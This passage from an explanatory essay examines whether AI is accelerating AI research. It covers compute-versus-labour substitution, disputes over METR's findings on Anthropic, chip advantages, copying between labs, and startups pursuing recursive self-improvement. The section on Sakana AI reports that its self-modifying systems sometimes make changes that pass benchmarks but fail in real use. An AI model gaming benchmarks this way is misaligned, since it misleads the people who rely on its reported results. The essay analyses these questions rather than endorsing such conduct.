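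Estimates of this kind depend on how fast efficiency improves, which is disputed, with figures ranging from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. Computing also grew alongside research effort in the past, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement researchers would have achieved without more chips.

### Do experiments need too much compute?

No matter how many ideas researchers have, they need chips to find out which ones work. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster coding just moves the bottleneck to the computing cluster and the people who verify results.

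The importance of this depends on how well extra research labour can replace extra compute. Economists describe it with an elasticity of substitution, σ:

research speed = (½ × labour^*ρ* + ½ × compute^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where σ = 1 / (1 − *ρ*)

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of labour times compute. Suppose AI multiplies a lab's research labour while its compute stays the same:

| σ | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
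|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour can't do more than double the speed. With σ at 2, there is no ceiling.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If labour and chips replace each other easily, a company should buy many more chips when chips get cheaper relative to researchers. In their basic model, σ was about 2.6, which would allow the loop to continue.

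A second version of the estimate accounts for useful experiments getting bigger as frontier models do, so that a given number of chips can run fewer of them. This version gave a σ of about zero, which would stop the loop almost completely. The data cover only four companies over ten years, which is too little to choose between the two results. Which is right depends on whether a lab can learn what it needs from small experiments, and the findings on transformers and other methods that work better at large scale suggest that it sometimes can't.

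### The dispute after METR's report

Both sides then debated METR's findings. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the doubled pace to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Effective compute depends on both training compute and methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the pace of overall progress. For example, if compute and methods each double twice a year, effective compute doubles four times a year. For it to double eight times a year with compute growth unchanged, methods would have to double six times a year, three times as often as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup in methods.

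She then assumes that σ is 1 and that labour and experiment compute are equally important. Under these assumptions, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She settles on about ten times, as if Anthropic's researchers did ten days' work each day, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff report a similar speed-up of twelve times, though such reports are weak confirmation.

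Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic had good reason to buy more chips for experiments once its researchers became more productive. He uses an equation from Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both grow fourfold, progress becomes four times as fast. Fourfold growth in labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast, and in compute alone 1.9 times. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%.

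Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR had concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That doesn't fully answer Tadepalli's argument, which is about research compute. But Tadepalli's explanation requires research compute to have grown faster than it did before October 2025, because steady growth was already part of the earlier pace. Anthropic could have done this by giving research a larger share of its chips.

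Ten times the labour could not have doubled Anthropic's pace if σ were close to zero and research compute had grown no faster than before. So either labour can replace compute fairly well, or extra compute caused much of the speedup. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell which explanation the evidence supports.

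If labour alone is enough, a lab with a better AI researcher could pull ahead of a rival with the same number of chips. But the lab also has to keep adding chips if Tadepalli is right, and several of its competitors can afford to do that too.

### Why more chips could count twice

Automated researchers run on chips, so a lab with more computing power can run more of these researchers. Epoch AI suggested in April that this could widen the gap between labs even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. It thought the effect was then "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

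Automating research can increase the advantage of having more chips. Suppose Alder has twice as many chips as Birch, each has the same number of human researchers, and σ is 1. If only people do research, Alder can run more experiments and is 1.4 times as fast as Birch. If AI does all the research and both labs divide their chips between AI researchers and experiments in the same way, Alder has twice the labour and twice the experiments, so it is twice as fast.

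This should hurt the Chinese labs most, since they have far fewer chips, but they are trying anyway. Chow reports that in March Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's MiMo model, named "self-evolution" as the top AI trend for the year ahead and said her team saw a practical way to achieve it. The differences in compute among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much smaller, and each company can rent more.

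### Secrecy and copying

A lab also helps its rivals do research when it sells a good research model. Birch's programmers can use Alder's coding agent to build Birch's next model, even if Alder's terms of service forbid it. Alder can keep its best model to itself for a few months, but it gives up revenue that would have paid for chips. Alder still has an advantage because it uses the model more heavily than its customers do. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as an ordinary user does.

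Anthropic evidently thinks the details of its research process are worth hiding. It said the redactions in METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Yet every rival could still learn from the report that AI could plausibly double a lab's pace, which gives them the same kind of encouragement that o1 did.

Automation could make copying either easier or harder. If AI agents' discoveries stay in a lab's internal records, fewer people might know enough to take them to a new employer. But AI also speeds up the follower. A hint that once took Birch's researchers two months to turn into a working method might take its agents a week. In the model of Alder's lead, AI would then raise *d* as well as *k*.

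### Companies founded to automate research

Several newer companies hope to build the loop without first becoming frontier labs. Recursive Superintelligence, which the AI researcher Richard Socher co-founded, works directly on self-improving AI. The similarly named Ricursive Intelligence, from two former Google researchers, wants to use AI to design better chips, which could eventually ease the compute shortage that limits software research. According to *The Warring States Period*, the chance of a breakthrough partly explains why investors fund such companies. Investors' risk is also limited, because if a startup fails and a larger lab buys it, they usually get their money back before anyone else is paid.

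Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has published more of its results than most. In 2024 it used a language model to invent a training method, DiscoPOP. In 2025 its Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, raised its score on a software engineering test by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it. Sakana also used another of its systems, ShinkaEvolve, to find a better way to balance the work among a model's experts.

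Sakana AI has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. It says the process can work on "modest, sample-efficient compute" and should become a public good rather than a winner-take-all asset. If it can work with so little compute, having more chips gives the largest labs less of an advantage than it seems to. Sakana AI's evidence is mixed. It cites its agent's victory over 804 people in a programming contest as a triumph of learning over brute force, but also credits "massive inference-time scaling". The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the software around a language model but left the model unchanged, so it did not attempt the most expensive step, training a better model.

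Sakana AI also reports that its systems sometimes make changes that pass benchmarks but fail in real use. A frontier lab would have the same problem on a larger scale. Sakana AI plans to publish its work openly, so any method that succeeds will be available to OpenAI and Anthropic, which can run it on far more chips.

### Is the loop stronger than copying?

METR's figures give a very rough estimate of *k*, the extra speed that each month of lead provides. Anthropic worked at 1.9 times the old pace in the year to October 2026, so it made about 23 months of progress. If its speed rose steadily from 1, it reached 2.8 by the end of the year, a gain of about 0.08 per month of progress. If AI caused 80% of that gain, *k* is about 0.06. The same calculation using the estimate of 1.4 that includes all developers gives a *k* of about 0.04.

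If rivals halve a lead every six months, they remove about 11% of it each month, so *d* is roughly twice *k*. OpenAI lost its lead in reasoning models faster than that. On these numbers, copying would shrink a leading lab's lead unless the lab had some other advantage. The public scores are consistent with this. Anthropic's research may have gone twice as fast as before for a year, but in November its best public model was level with OpenAI's.

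The estimate could soon be out of date. It assumes each month of progress adds the same amount of speed, but AI that learned to choose good experiments could add much more at once. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In that case even a two-month lead might be enough, because the follower could still be copying last month's model when the leader's research was already several times faster.
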